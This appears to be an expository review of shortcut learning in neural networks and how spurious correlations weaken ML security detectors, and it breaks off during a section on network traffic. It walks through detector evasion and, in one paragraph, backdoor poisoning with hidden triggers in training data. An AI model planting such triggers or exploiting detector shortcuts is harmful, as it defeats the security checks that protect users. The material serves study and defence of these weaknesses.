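# Shortcut learning in neural networks and its use to evade security detectors

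## What is a shortcut, and when is a correlation spurious?

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine-learning models, especially neural networks, to solve a task using a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data. The standard example is a model that recognises cows by the grass around them. It does well on ordinary photographs but fails on a cow on a beach. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) collected such failures from image recognition, language processing, game playing and hiring software, and argued that many are symptoms of one underlying problem.

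Security detectors, which separate malicious files, e-mails or network traffic from harmless ones, often learn from examples too. They can pick up shortcuts in the same way, but they also face attackers who want them to fail.

### How a classifier learns, and what an ordinary test misses

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers train it on examples whose labels they already know, using an algorithm that adjusts the model's numerical parameters until its outputs mostly match those labels. A neural network has many parameters arranged in layers, and training, rather than developers, determines which features of the raw pixels, words or bytes it uses. A feature can be anything from the colour of one pixel to the presence of a web address in a file. A detector is a classifier with two labels, malicious and benign.

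A high score on the training examples proves very little, because a sufficiently complex model can learn an entire training set without learning anything that carries over to new cases, as *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (Lones, 2021) points out. Developers therefore hold back part of the data, usually chosen at random, and score the finished model on that part. For a detector, the two most important figures are the detection rate, the share of malicious inputs it flags, and the false-positive rate, the share of benign inputs it flags. Interpreting them requires considering both together, along with the ratio of benign to malicious inputs in real traffic. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a detector with a detection rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%. If benign inputs outnumber malicious ones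 by a hundred to one, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches.

A test on held-back data is in-distribution because the test data come from the same source as the training data. Random splitting gives both portions the same regularities, including accidental ones. If nine in ten cow pictures show grass, roughly nine in ten of those in the test set will too, so a rule based on grass will score about as well in the test as in training. A larger test set from the same collection does not solve this problem. Lones describes a case in which one piece of equipment produced both the training and the test data. A model that has learned the quirks of that equipment will probably fail on data from another device, but the test will not reveal this.

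An out-of-distribution test uses data from a different source, where the accidental link may no longer hold. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals outside its training data. It had learned to identify the hospital system, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, the network could make reasonably good predictions while learning little about the disease.

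### Clever Hans

Psychologists met the same problem more than a century ago. Wilhelm von Osten, a German schoolteacher, exhibited his horse Hans as able to do arithmetic and tell the time. Hans answered by tapping a hoof. In 1904 a commission of 13 people, including a veterinarian and a circus manager, looked for trickery and found none.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions of questioning, and in 1907 he explained the performance. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. He also failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer. Questioners unknowingly tensed slightly as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when the horse reached it, and Hans stopped tapping at that cue. Pfungst had in effect run an intervention test, in which he changed a suspected feature, left the rest alone, and watched whether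 the answers changed. Machine-learning researchers still call reliance on a shortcut "Clever Hans behaviour".

Another story, even more widely told in the field, is probably untrue. In it, the US military trains a network to recognise tanks, but the network learns the weather instead, because the photographs with tanks were taken on different days from those without. Lones tells it as a legend, and the online essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* concludes that it probably never happened. The LessWrong post *machine learning and unintended consequences* reproduces an e-mail in which Ed Fredkin claims to be the source of the story. He writes that about half a century earlier he heard a talk on a network that could pick out the picture with tanks, and objected that the tank picture showed a sunny day and the other a cloudy one. If he remembers correctly, the story began as his guess about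 someone else's experiment.

### Four kinds of decision rule

Geirhos and colleagues make the idea of a shortcut precise with a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same arrangement, but it guessed randomly on pictures that broke the arrangement, because it had learned where the objects were and ignored what they looked like.

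At least three rules fit the training pictures equally well. One uses shape, one uses location, and one uses the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. In-distribution testing cannot distinguish these rules. Geirhos and colleagues build on this example with a taxonomy that sorts decision rules by the tests they pass.

| Decision rule | Training data | In-distribution test | Out-of-distribution test | Example with stars and moons |
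|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-solution | fails | fails | fails | answer "star" whenever the picture contains a white pixel |
| Overfitting solution | passes | fails | fails | memorise the individual training pictures |
| Shortcut | passes | passes | fails | go by location, or count white pixels |
| Intended solution | passes | passes | passes | go by shape |

The out-of-distribution tests in the last column expose only the shortcuts whose correlation they happen to break. Randomising the size of the objects defeats the rule that counts white pixels but not the rule based on location. A model that passes one test can therefore still rely on other shortcuts that nobody has tested for. Geirhos and colleagues also ask that such a test have a well-defined intended answer. White noise is out of distribution for a network trained on photographs, but it has no correct label.

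A network with a shortcut still generalises far beyond its training data, but in a direction that its developers did not intend. For example, standard image networks label some abstract patterns "guitar" with high certainty, although the patterns resemble nothing in the training images.

### Three senses of "spurious"

A shortcut relies on a spurious correlation, but researchers use "spurious" in at least three senses, and a feature can be spurious in one sense but not in another.

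The oldest sense of "spurious" is causal. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) begins with the definition from statistics, in which a correlation is spurious if it arises by coincidence or through an outside variable. An outside variable that drives both of the others is called a confounder. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) uses the moon as an example. The moon's phase affects both the tidal range and the brightness of the night, so the two are correlated, but lighting up the sky would not change the tides. This correlation is spurious in the causal sense, but it is also stable, so a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do fairly well.

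Under the causal definition, then, some useful correlations are spurious. The definition is also hard to apply, because establishing a cause usually requires intervening, which a fixed training set doesn't allow. That may be why machine-learning researchers rarely use it. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers on spurious correlations and related problems and found only 12 that took the causal approach.

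In Bell and Wang's count, the most common reason for calling a correlation spurious, given in 126 papers, was that it failed to generalise, meaning that it held in the training data but failed on other data. Ye and colleagues lean towards this view when they write that these correlations tend to change as real-world data shift. But for any correlation one can imagine a distribution in which it fails, so requiring it to hold everywhere would make every correlation spurious. Authors therefore have to specify which shifts count, and Bell and Wang complain that they seldom do. Whether a given feature counts as spurious can depend on whether the model has to work in another city or on another continent.

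The third sense depends on the model's purpose. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey from the Technical University of Darmstadt and partner institutes, formally defines a correlation between the target and an input feature as spurious when the feature is not among those relevant to solving the task in the intended way. The survey's running example is a classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds. If the aim is to judge the bird by its own characteristics, the correlation between water in the background and the label "waterbird" is spurious. If the aim is to judge the same pictures by habitat, the background is the relevant feature and the bird's appearance is the spurious one.

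Under this definition, the strength of a correlation does not affect whether it is spurious, but the two surveys disagree on this point. Ye and colleagues require a spurious attribute to be non-predictive of the class. The Darmstadt group objects that a correlation can be perfect in the data and still be spurious. The objection seems right for detectors, where a perfect correlation is the most dangerous kind because no training example contradicts a rule built on it.

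The purpose-based sense also has a weakness, because papers that use it often don't define "relevant". Bell and Wang found 104 papers that relied on relevance, and they argue that judgements of relevance depend more on what researchers expect of a model than on anything in the data. Other papers used the criterion of what a human would use (53) or the harm a correlation might do (80), and many gave more than one reason. Human practice is an uncertain guide in security, where a detector may read raw bytes that no analyst would judge by eye.

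Arp and colleagues give the example of a network intrusion dataset in which most of the attacks come from one region of the network. A model may learn to flag that region's IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on a network, without learning anything general about attacks. The address range is a spurious signal if the aim is to recognise attack patterns, but an operator who only wants to block one current campaign from those addresses could reasonably use it. Because a correlation can be spurious in one setting and valid in another, Arp and colleagues recommend that developers set the objective in advance and then check whether what the model has learned serves it. For malware, they say that a robust detector should pick up features related to malicious activity.

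For a detector, it makes sense to define a spurious correlation by both the detector's purpose and how well the correlation generalises. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but is not part of the task and can fail elsewhere. A core feature, such as what a program does when it runs, bears on the task itself. A shortcut is a learned decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation and does well on ordinary test data.

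A spurious correlation is a property of the data and the task, and it can exist without a model learning a shortcut from it. Geirhos and colleagues note, for example, that a convolutional network, which applies the same pattern-matching at every position in an image, could not have taken the location shortcut in the star-and-moon problem. Still, training tends to favour shortcuts when they are the easier rule to learn.

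The source of a spurious correlation affects what can be done about it. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so even a perfectly representative set of photographs would contain that correlation. The Darmstadt survey calls such correlations world-induced. If only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature, the correlation comes from how the data was collected, and the survey calls it sampling-induced. Better collection can remove the correlation with the signature, but the one with water will remain unless the collectors deliberately seek out birds in unusual places.

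Three other faults can make a model look better or worse than it is, and they are easy to confuse with shortcuts. An overfitted model relies on peculiarities of individual training examples, and an ordinary test exposes this because fresh examples from the same source lack them. Data leakage occurs when training uses information that would be unavailable in real use, for instance when developers choose features by looking at the test set, and it inflates the test score. Label noise means that some labels are wrong, a frequent problem in security, where malware labels often come from outside services whose verdicts are not always consistent. A model can learn a shortcut even when the data is correctly labelled and the training and test sets are cleanly separated.

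### When someone breaks the correlation on purpose

An image classifier that relies on grass to identify cows can fail when a cow is on a beach. Such photos occur by chance, not because someone is trying to fool the classifier, so a developer can at least try to estimate how often the correlation between cows and grass will break. The classifier may even be tolerable for a user who only photographs pastures.

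An attacker makes that estimate unreliable. Evasion means altering a malicious input so that a trained detector classifies it as benign. If a detector treats an incidental feature as a sign that a file is harmless, the attacker can look for a way to add that feature to a harmful file. Because the feature has no part in what makes the file malicious, the malware can still work. The rarity of that combination in past data is then a poor guide to how often it will occur once attackers know that it works. Arp and colleagues therefore advise developers to assume an adaptive adversary, who studies the system and searches for its weaknesses. They reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and judged the treatment of such threats at least partly inadequate in more than half.

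The generalisation-based sense leaves open which distributions a detector has to work on. These include any that its attackers can produce. For example, an IP range that has reliably indicated attacks for years stops doing so when the attackers move to other machines.

An attacker can evade a detector without exploiting a shortcut. For example, Arp and colleagues mention that imprecise parsing of a file can let an attacker hide malicious content from the model. Shortcuts may also be only part of the explanation for adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that overturn a model's prediction. Geirhos and colleagues attribute these "at least partly" to shortcut learning.

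Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker alters the training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. In one form, the backdoor, the attacker adds a small number of training examples that contain a chosen pattern, called the trigger, and carry the label the attacker wants. The trained model behaves normally on ordinary inputs and gives the attacker's label whenever the trigger appears. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* treats the trigger as a spurious feature whose correlation with the label exists only because someone put it into the dataset.

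## Why do networks learn a shortcut when a better rule exists?

Sometimes the shortcut is the better predictor in the training data, and a well-trained network should use it. Suppose a detector receives two yes-or-no features of each file. The core feature matches the label for 90% of the training files and the shortcut for 95%, perhaps because the malicious and benign files came from different collections. The two classes are equally common, and within each class the two features' errors are independent.

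Each feature is +1 when it points to "malicious" and −1 when it points to "benign". The best rule multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and flags the file if the sum is positive. The weight for a feature that agrees with the label at rate p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which gives ln 9 = 2.20 for the core feature and ln 19 = 2.94 for the shortcut. Because 2.94 is larger than 2.20, the rule follows the shortcut whenever the two features disagree.

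| Core feature | Shortcut | Share of training data | Answer of the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 85.5% | right |
| right | wrong | 4.5% | wrong |
| wrong | right | 9.5% | right |
| wrong | wrong | 0.5% | wrong |

The rule is right 95% of the time, the same as the shortcut alone. The core feature affects only the rule's confidence, which is 99.4% when the core feature and the shortcut agree and 68% when they disagree. If the shortcut becomes random in new data, accuracy drops to 50%, although the core feature alone would still give 90%. A better training algorithm would not help, because the rule is already optimal for the training data. More core features might help, because two independent ones that are each 90% reliable have a combined weight of 4.39 when they agree, enough to override the shortcut.

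Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, trained a network on Colored MNIST, a well-known dataset with this structure. The task is to tell handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a rule based on shape is right at most 75% of the time. The digit's colour agrees with the label in 90% of one training set and 80% of another, but in only 10% of the test set. The network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% in the test, while a network that saw the digits in grey scored 73.0% in the test. Pezeshki and colleagues present this as a case of the mechanism they propose, but an ideal classifier would also have followed colour, because colour predicts the training labels better than shape does.

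### When the core feature is always right

The weight ln(p/(1 − p)) grows without limit as p approaches 100%, so a core feature that always agrees with the label should outweigh any shortcut that sometimes doesn't. The explanation above therefore fails for tasks that have such a feature. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that many standard tasks do. In the Waterbirds pictures, for example, the bird's body determines the label regardless of the background.

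Networks use shortcuts even on tasks where a better rule exists. Researchers use CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to train networks to recognise blond hair. The hair is visible, but most of the blond people are women, so gender can serve as a shortcut. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a standard image network on CelebA and got 94.61% accuracy overall but only 40.35% on the worst group. Blond men, the rarest group, made up 1,387 of about 162,000 training images. Accuracy on the worst group depends considerably on the training settings. With ordinary training, Puli and colleagues got 72.8% on that group when they chose the settings by its accuracy, and 57.5% when they chose them without information about the groups.

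A network gives each input a score, and the sign of the score is its answer. The margin is the score multiplied by the true label (+1 or −1), so it is positive when the answer is right and larger when the network is more confident in that right answer. The usual loss function, cross-entropy, assigns each example a penalty of ln(1 + e^(−margin)). Gradient descent changes the network's weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the average penalty fastest. Because the penalty depends only on the margin, a shortcut lowers it as much as a core feature that produces the same margin.

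### Simple rules come first

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) attributes shortcut learning to simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to find simple rules. Other researchers had used the same tendency to explain why networks generalise well. The paper calls one feature simpler than another if a boundary with fewer straight pieces is enough to reach the best accuracy the feature allows. A linear feature needs one threshold to separate the classes, while a "5-slab" feature, in which the classes alternate in five bands, needs four. Either feature can predict the label perfectly.

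In one experiment, researchers trained networks on data with one linear feature and up to 249 slab features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features a network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, so that it carried no information about the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 249 slab features had no effect. The networks were able to learn the slab features, and reached 100% accuracy with them once the linear feature was removed.

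An image version of the experiment gave the same result. Each picture had a handwritten digit above a photograph, either a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs.

The most directly relevant experiment used a linear feature that predicted the label with 95% accuracy and slab features that predicted it with 100% accuracy. Networks still relied on the linear feature and scored 94% to 95% on test data, even after an extensive search over training settings. Their training accuracy was higher, up to 99.9%, so they had apparently memorised many of the training examples that the linear feature got wrong.

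Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the effect for networks with one hidden layer between input and output, trained on data with one linear and one 3-slab feature. After a fixed number of training steps, the weight on the linear feature exceeds the weight on the slab feature by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of inputs.

It is less clear how far this applies to real data. Shah and colleagues only hypothesize that real spurious features are simple. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because "feature" had no general, rigorous definition. They define the term, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

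### How an early lead can last

Puli and colleagues object that simplicity bias describes what a network learns early in training but doesn't explain why it doesn't learn the better rule later. One answer is gradient starvation, a term that *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced for cases in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

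Because of the loss function, an example's influence on each step of gradient descent is proportional to 1/(1 + e^margin). This is 0.5 at a margin of 0 but 0.0067 at a margin of 5, about 75 times smaller. So once the shortcut classifies an example confidently, that example contributes almost nothing to learning any other feature, even if it contains a good core feature.

Pezeshki and colleagues showed this with points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the two classes. The network then used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard ways of discouraging overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

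They also proved a general result by assuming that the network is linear in its parameters, which is a reasonable approximation for very wide networks, and that the learning of two features is weakly coupled. Strengthening the stronger feature then reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. Their example is a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network that learns to follow the arrows makes no errors on the book, so training no longer pushes it to learn chess. Starvation does no harm if the arrows also appear in later games, and it may even prevent overfitting.

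*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) describes a related delay in an even easier task. The core feature equals the label, and the shortcut equals the label with probability p and its opposite otherwise. A linear model, which adds up weighted features, does best by giving the shortcut no weight, because any weight on it lowers the margin on the examples where the shortcut is wrong. But gradient descent begins by averaging over all examples, so with p = 0.95, its first step adds 0.9 to the shortcut's weight for every 1.0 it adds to the core feature's weight.

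Later training steps reduce the network's reliance on the shortcut very slowly, because the gradients shrink as the margins grow. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the ratio of the shortcut's contribution to the core feature's declines in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time, and that it declines more slowly when the shortcut is more strongly correlated with the label. At that rate, increasing training time from a thousand units to a million only halves the ratio. They call this effect a statistical skew.

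To isolate the effect in neural networks, the researchers made two copies of a set of images, one in which the shortcut matched the label and one in which it opposed the label. Training on both copies gave a baseline. They then duplicated the matching images until they had ten for every opposing image. The duplicates added no new information about the core feature, but they made the networks rely more on the shortcut.

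The most complete recent theory, presented by LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, combines a simple shortcut with a complex core rule. The core rule is exclusive-or, in which the label is positive if two inputs differ and negative if they match. Neither input alone helps predict the label. A third input, the shortcut, agrees with the label in all but a small minority of examples, and the remaining inputs are noise.

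LaBonte and Muthukumar followed a network with one hidden layer through ordinary training. The shortcut's weights grow exponentially fast. The majority examples then have large margins, learning slows, and the weights that would express exclusive-or remain small. Earlier work had shown that such a network can learn exclusive-or from a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of inputs. They proved that this is not enough data when the shortcut is present, and that the network ends up nearly always right on the majority and nearly always wrong on the minority.

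The proof covers only extreme correlations, in which the minority's share shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. When that share stays fixed, there is preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns exclusive-or. It also keeps the shortcut, in a separate group of neurons.

### Why large margins can favour the shortcut

Even unlimited training may not stop a model from using the shortcut. If a linear model can separate the training data perfectly, gradient descent on cross-entropy gradually approaches the max-margin classifier. This is the classifier with the smallest weights, measured by their norm (the square root of the sum of their squares), that still gives every example a margin of at least 1. Whether the model uses the shortcut in the long run therefore depends on whether doing so allows smaller weights.

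In the two-feature task of Nagarajan and colleagues, the classifier does not learn the shortcut. With real images, however, they found that a linear classifier needs larger weights to separate more images by their content, which is the core feature. The classifier can therefore keep its weights smaller by using the shortcut for most images and the core feature only for the few on which the shortcut fails. They call this a geometric skew. They did not explain why separating more images requires larger weights, though they suspect that larger samples contain more of the rare and difficult cases.

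Their theorem puts a lower limit on the weight of the shortcut. Let r be the norm needed to classify the minority examples by the core feature, divided by the norm needed to classify all examples by that feature. If the shortcut takes the values +1 and −1, its weight is at least 1 − 2√r. For r = 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the shortcut then lowers the margin by at least 1.2, which is enough to turn a correct answer with a margin of 1 into a wrong one. When there is no spurious correlation, the two norms are similar and the weight must be close to zero.

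Puli and colleagues found a version of shortcut learning in which the model memorises the exceptions to the shortcut. Each of their inputs has 300 numbers. One is a core feature that always equals the label, one is a shortcut that agrees with the label 90% of the time and is ten times larger than the core feature, and the other 298 are random noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. After 50,000 passes through the training data, the model had 100% training accuracy and less than 40% test accuracy. Its training loss was about a billionth, so the low test accuracy was not caused by ending training too early.

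The shortcut needs only a small weight because its values are large. A weight of 0.1 on it produces a margin of 1, while the core feature needs a weight of 1 to produce the same margin. The shortcut misclassifies about 100 of the training examples, but the model can correct these using their noise. Each example has hundreds of random numbers, so the model can find weights that strongly favour those particular examples and have little effect on the rest. These weights are useless on new data, where accuracy on examples that contradict the shortcut was about 30%.

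Puli and colleagues proved that the max-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect core feature if exceptions to the shortcut are few enough, the noise has enough dimensions and the shortcut is large enough. Other researchers had suggested that shortcut learning comes from overparameterisation, which means having more parameters than training examples. But the model Puli and colleagues studied learned the shortcut with 300 parameters and 1,000 examples, so overparameterisation isn't necessary for shortcut learning.

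### Easy to extract, or good at predicting?

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. Making one feature ten times larger than another does not change how well either predicts the label. Under these definitions, a shortcut is more available but less predictive than another feature. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) also defines shortcut features by comparing one feature with another.

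Hermann and colleagues generated data from two hidden quantities, a core feature and a shortcut. They spread each across 100 input numbers and multiplied one of them to make it more available to the network. The best statistical classifier for these data also uses the shortcut to some extent, so they measured only how much more a network relied on it than that classifier did. When the core feature was 90% predictive and the shortcut 85%, a network still relied too much on the shortcut if the shortcut's signal was 64 times as strong as the core feature's. This excess reliance was greater in deeper networks.

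In another experiment, the two features were the colours of a circle and a square, and the larger a shape was, the more available its colour. ResNet-18, a common image network, relied too much on the larger shape's colour even when it was the less predictive of the two. This may be why networks often use backgrounds, which usually cover more of a picture than the object does. By the same reasoning, a pattern that recurs throughout a file would be more available than one that occurs once, but these experiments used only synthetic data and images.

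### Where the explanations conflict

According to all these accounts, whether a network uses a feature depends on more than the feature's predictive power, and the examples that contradict the shortcut matter most but have too little influence when they are rare. Some of the accounts' other claims look incompatible.

Researchers disagree about how margins affect shortcut learning. Shah and colleagues argue that a large-margin network would use all the predictive features, but that networks rely on the simplest one at the expense of the margin. Puli and colleagues argue that maximising the margin causes shortcut learning. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile these claims. Training maximises the margin in the network's internal representation, and that margin can be large even when a small change to the input is enough to cross the decision boundary. If that is right, the two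 groups are mostly describing different margins.

The accounts also differ on linear models. Hermann and colleagues found almost no excess reliance on shortcuts in linear models, and proved under simplifying assumptions that availability does not bias them. Yet Nagarajan's and Puli's groups analysed failures that do occur in linear models. This may be because Hermann and colleagues' inputs contained two features and no separate noise, so a linear model had nothing it could use to memorise the exceptions. Puli and colleagues likewise say that an earlier analysis found no such problem in linear models because it left out the noise. Real inputs contain plenty of noise, so it would be unwise to assume that a linear detector is safe.

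The success of a remedy does not show which cause is right. Pezeshki and colleagues used the theory of gradient starvation to derive a penalty on large outputs, which reduces reliance on shortcuts. Puli and colleagues showed that the penalty also works in their linear task, where an assumption behind that theory fails. They attribute its success to more equal margins across examples.

It is also unclear whether networks eventually learn the better rule or never do. In Nagarajan and colleagues' simplest task, networks do learn it, but only after an impractically long time. In Puli and colleagues' task, more training leads to the wrong rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar have a proof for extreme correlations but only preliminary evidence for milder ones. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism explains shortcut learning even in the simplest tasks, which seems the most reasonable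 reading of the evidence so far.

### Where in the network does it happen?

These theories mostly treat small or simplified networks. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, looked for the effect in four standard image networks. They divided each network into six consecutive blocks of layers and trained it on clean data, where the shortcut was uninformative, and on skewed data, where it nearly always matched the label. The shortcuts were a handwritten digit blended into the corner of a photograph, the background in Waterbirds, and gender in CelebA.

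With the digit as the shortcut, the skew raised the error rate on clean test images from 7.2% to 52.4% in the worst-affected network and from 1.9% to 11.6% in the least affected.

They then trained hybrid networks, in which some blocks learned from clean data and the others from skewed data. If the error falls when only the early blocks learn from clean data, the early blocks of the original network must have been encoding the spurious feature. If some extra error remains when only the early blocks learn from skewed data, those blocks must have lost part of the core feature.

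No single block accounted for the whole effect. Tsoy and Konstantinov summarise the pattern as shallow layers encoding spurious features and deep layers forgetting core ones. This summary fits the digit shortcut well, since about 80% of the encoding in one network arose in the second and third blocks. It fits CelebA less well. There, 59% to 65% of the encoding arose in the fifth of six blocks, presumably because a person's gender is harder to extract from a photograph than a digit in a fixed corner.

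When the shortcut was most common, the final layer accounted for 67% to 88% of the forgetting, depending on the dataset and network, meaning that training only that layer on clean data removed most of the extra error. "Forgetting" may be too strong a word, because the earlier layers still carried much of the information about the core feature and the final layer used it poorly. However, these networks had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and could have learned many of their core features there.

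The location of the encoding depended mainly on the dataset and the network's architecture, which together explained more than 80% of the variation. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that countering a shortcut by adjusting particular layers requires choosing those layers separately for each dataset and architecture.

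## Which shortcuts have been found in security detectors?

A common cause of spurious correlations in security datasets is that malicious and benign examples rarely come from the same source. A malware researcher may take harmless apps from an official store and harmful ones from wherever virus scanners have flagged them. A team studying network attacks may record normal traffic on its own network and launch the attacks from machines outside it. Any difference between the sources then separates the labels, even if it has nothing to do with an attack.

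Better data is hard to get. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) point out in *AI/ML for Network Security* that few datasets are public because network traffic contains users' private information and details that companies consider proprietary. Most public datasets come from simulations or small test networks, or lost much of their value when they were anonymised. Network traffic is also harder to label than photographs, because the labeller has to understand protocols and network design.

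### Android apps and their markets

AndroZoo is a research archive of more than 11 million Android apps from 18 sources. Arp and colleagues found that a random app from the archive has about an 80% chance of coming from Google Play, the official store, while an app flagged by at least ten virus scanners has a 70% chance of coming from a Chinese market. Researchers who ignore this difference will get mostly Google Play apps in the benign class and mostly apps from Chinese markets in the malicious one.

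To measure the effect, Arp and colleagues built two datasets with the same 10,000 benign apps from Google Play. They added 1,000 malicious apps from two Chinese markets to one dataset and 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play to the other. They trained a linear classifier on each dataset, using the features of an earlier detector called DREBIN. The detection rate was 96.4% with malware from the Chinese markets and 84.6% with malware from Google Play. With the features of another detector, OPSEQS, the rates were 88.3% and 73.4%.

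One of the malware classifier's five strongest signs of a benign app was the web address play.google.com, so it had learned, at least in part, which store an app came from. Overall accuracy with the DREBIN features fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, which hardly revealed the problem. Only one app in eleven was malicious, so missing another 118 of the 1,000 malicious apps lowers accuracy by about one percentage point.

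This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the market, because the two datasets contain different malware. Malicious apps that got into the official store may be harder to detect for other reasons. A more direct test would remove the store's address from the apps and measure how the predictions change.

### Program code

VulDeePecker is a neural network that searches short snippets of source code for vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit. Arp and colleagues examined it using 39,757 snippets, of which 26% were labeled vulnerable. The flaws involved buffers, the blocks of memory that a program sets aside for data. Some buffer sizes occurred almost entirely in one class: 115 of the 116 buffers of size 32 were in snippets without a vulnerability, as were 96 of the 100 buffers of size 1,024. A buffer's size alone does not make code safe, so any rule based on it would be a shortcut.

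Attributions for the training snippets gave high scores to brackets, commas and the placeholders that VulDeePecker substitutes for numbers. A placeholder was among the ten most important tokens in 70.8% of the snippets. Arp and colleagues concluded that the network relied on combinations of artefacts, partly because the placeholders often stood for buffer sizes. But the substitution also hides the sizes, so the network could not have used the fact that a buffer had size 32. The counts are therefore weaker evidence for this shortcut than they appear.

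A linear classifier that used only sequences of three tokens, and had 18 times fewer parameters than VulDeePecker, detected 96.3% of the vulnerable snippets at a false-positive rate of 2.9%, while VulDeePecker detected 81.8%. VulDeePecker's ability to process a whole sequence in order evidently contributed little. It also cuts each snippet off after 50 tokens, which sometimes removes the information needed to decide whether the code is vulnerable.

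In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) gave a standard classifier only the number of times each word occurred in a function, a self-contained unit of a program. They compared its F1 score with that of the leading detector on each of three popular datasets. The F1 score combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable, and is high only if both are high. The last column below gives the F1 score for calling every function vulnerable, calculated from the share of vulnerable functions in the whole dataset.

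| Dataset | Share labelled vulnerable | Leading detector | Word counts only | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 4.5% | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Devign | 47.9% | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| DiverseVul | 5.4% | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Only the BigVul result is striking. On Devign, word counts did slightly worse than flagging everything, although their accuracy of 63% is better than the 52% from calling everything secure. On DiverseVul, they were almost useless. Risse and colleagues acknowledge that they have proved only that some of these datasets allow high scores without any analysis of the code's structure, not that the leading detectors rely on spurious correlations.

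They also reviewed 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each dataset. Only 151 of the 300 actually contained the vulnerability, and the researchers needed information from outside the function to confirm each one. For 82 of 90 functions labelled secure, they could devise a surrounding program that would make the function vulnerable. They infer that detectors which examine functions in isolation must get their high scores from something other than detecting vulnerabilities. This doesn't quite follow, because a function may contain legitimate clues that make a vulnerability more likely without proving that it exists.

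In BigVul, only 39 of the 100 reviewed functions labelled vulnerable really were. If that sample is typical, even a perfect detector of vulnerabilities would flag only 39% of the functions labelled vulnerable, and its F1 score could not exceed about 0.56. A detector that scores 0.96 must therefore be predicting the labels by some means other than finding vulnerabilities. Many of the wrong labels arose because the dataset marks every function changed by a security patch as vulnerable, including those that programmers changed only to fit the repair or to tidy up. A model may therefore learn to recognise the kinds of functions that patches change instead of vulnerabilities.

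The clearest test on program code is of authorship attribution, in which a model identifies the programmer from coding style. Arp and colleagues used 1,632 files from a programming competition in which 204 people solved the same eight problems, so a model could not identify authors by subject. However, many competitors saved time by pasting a personal template into every file, and these templates included code that the solution never used.

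When the researchers removed unused code from the test files, the accuracy of two leading methods fell by 48%. After they removed it from the training files too and retrained the models, accuracy returned to within 6% and 7% of the original figures. The files therefore contained enough information about style to identify most authors, but the original models had relied on the templates. Simplicity bias and gradient starvation would both predict this, though the experiment does not show which mechanism was responsible.

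### Network traffic

Jacobs and colleagues reproduced several published traffic classifiers and examined them with Trustee, their tool for approximating a model with a small decision tree. One classifier was built to distinguish ordinary traffic from traffic sent through a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts a user's connection. Its input was the first 784 bytes of each session, and its developers had reported precision and detection rates of at least 99.9%.

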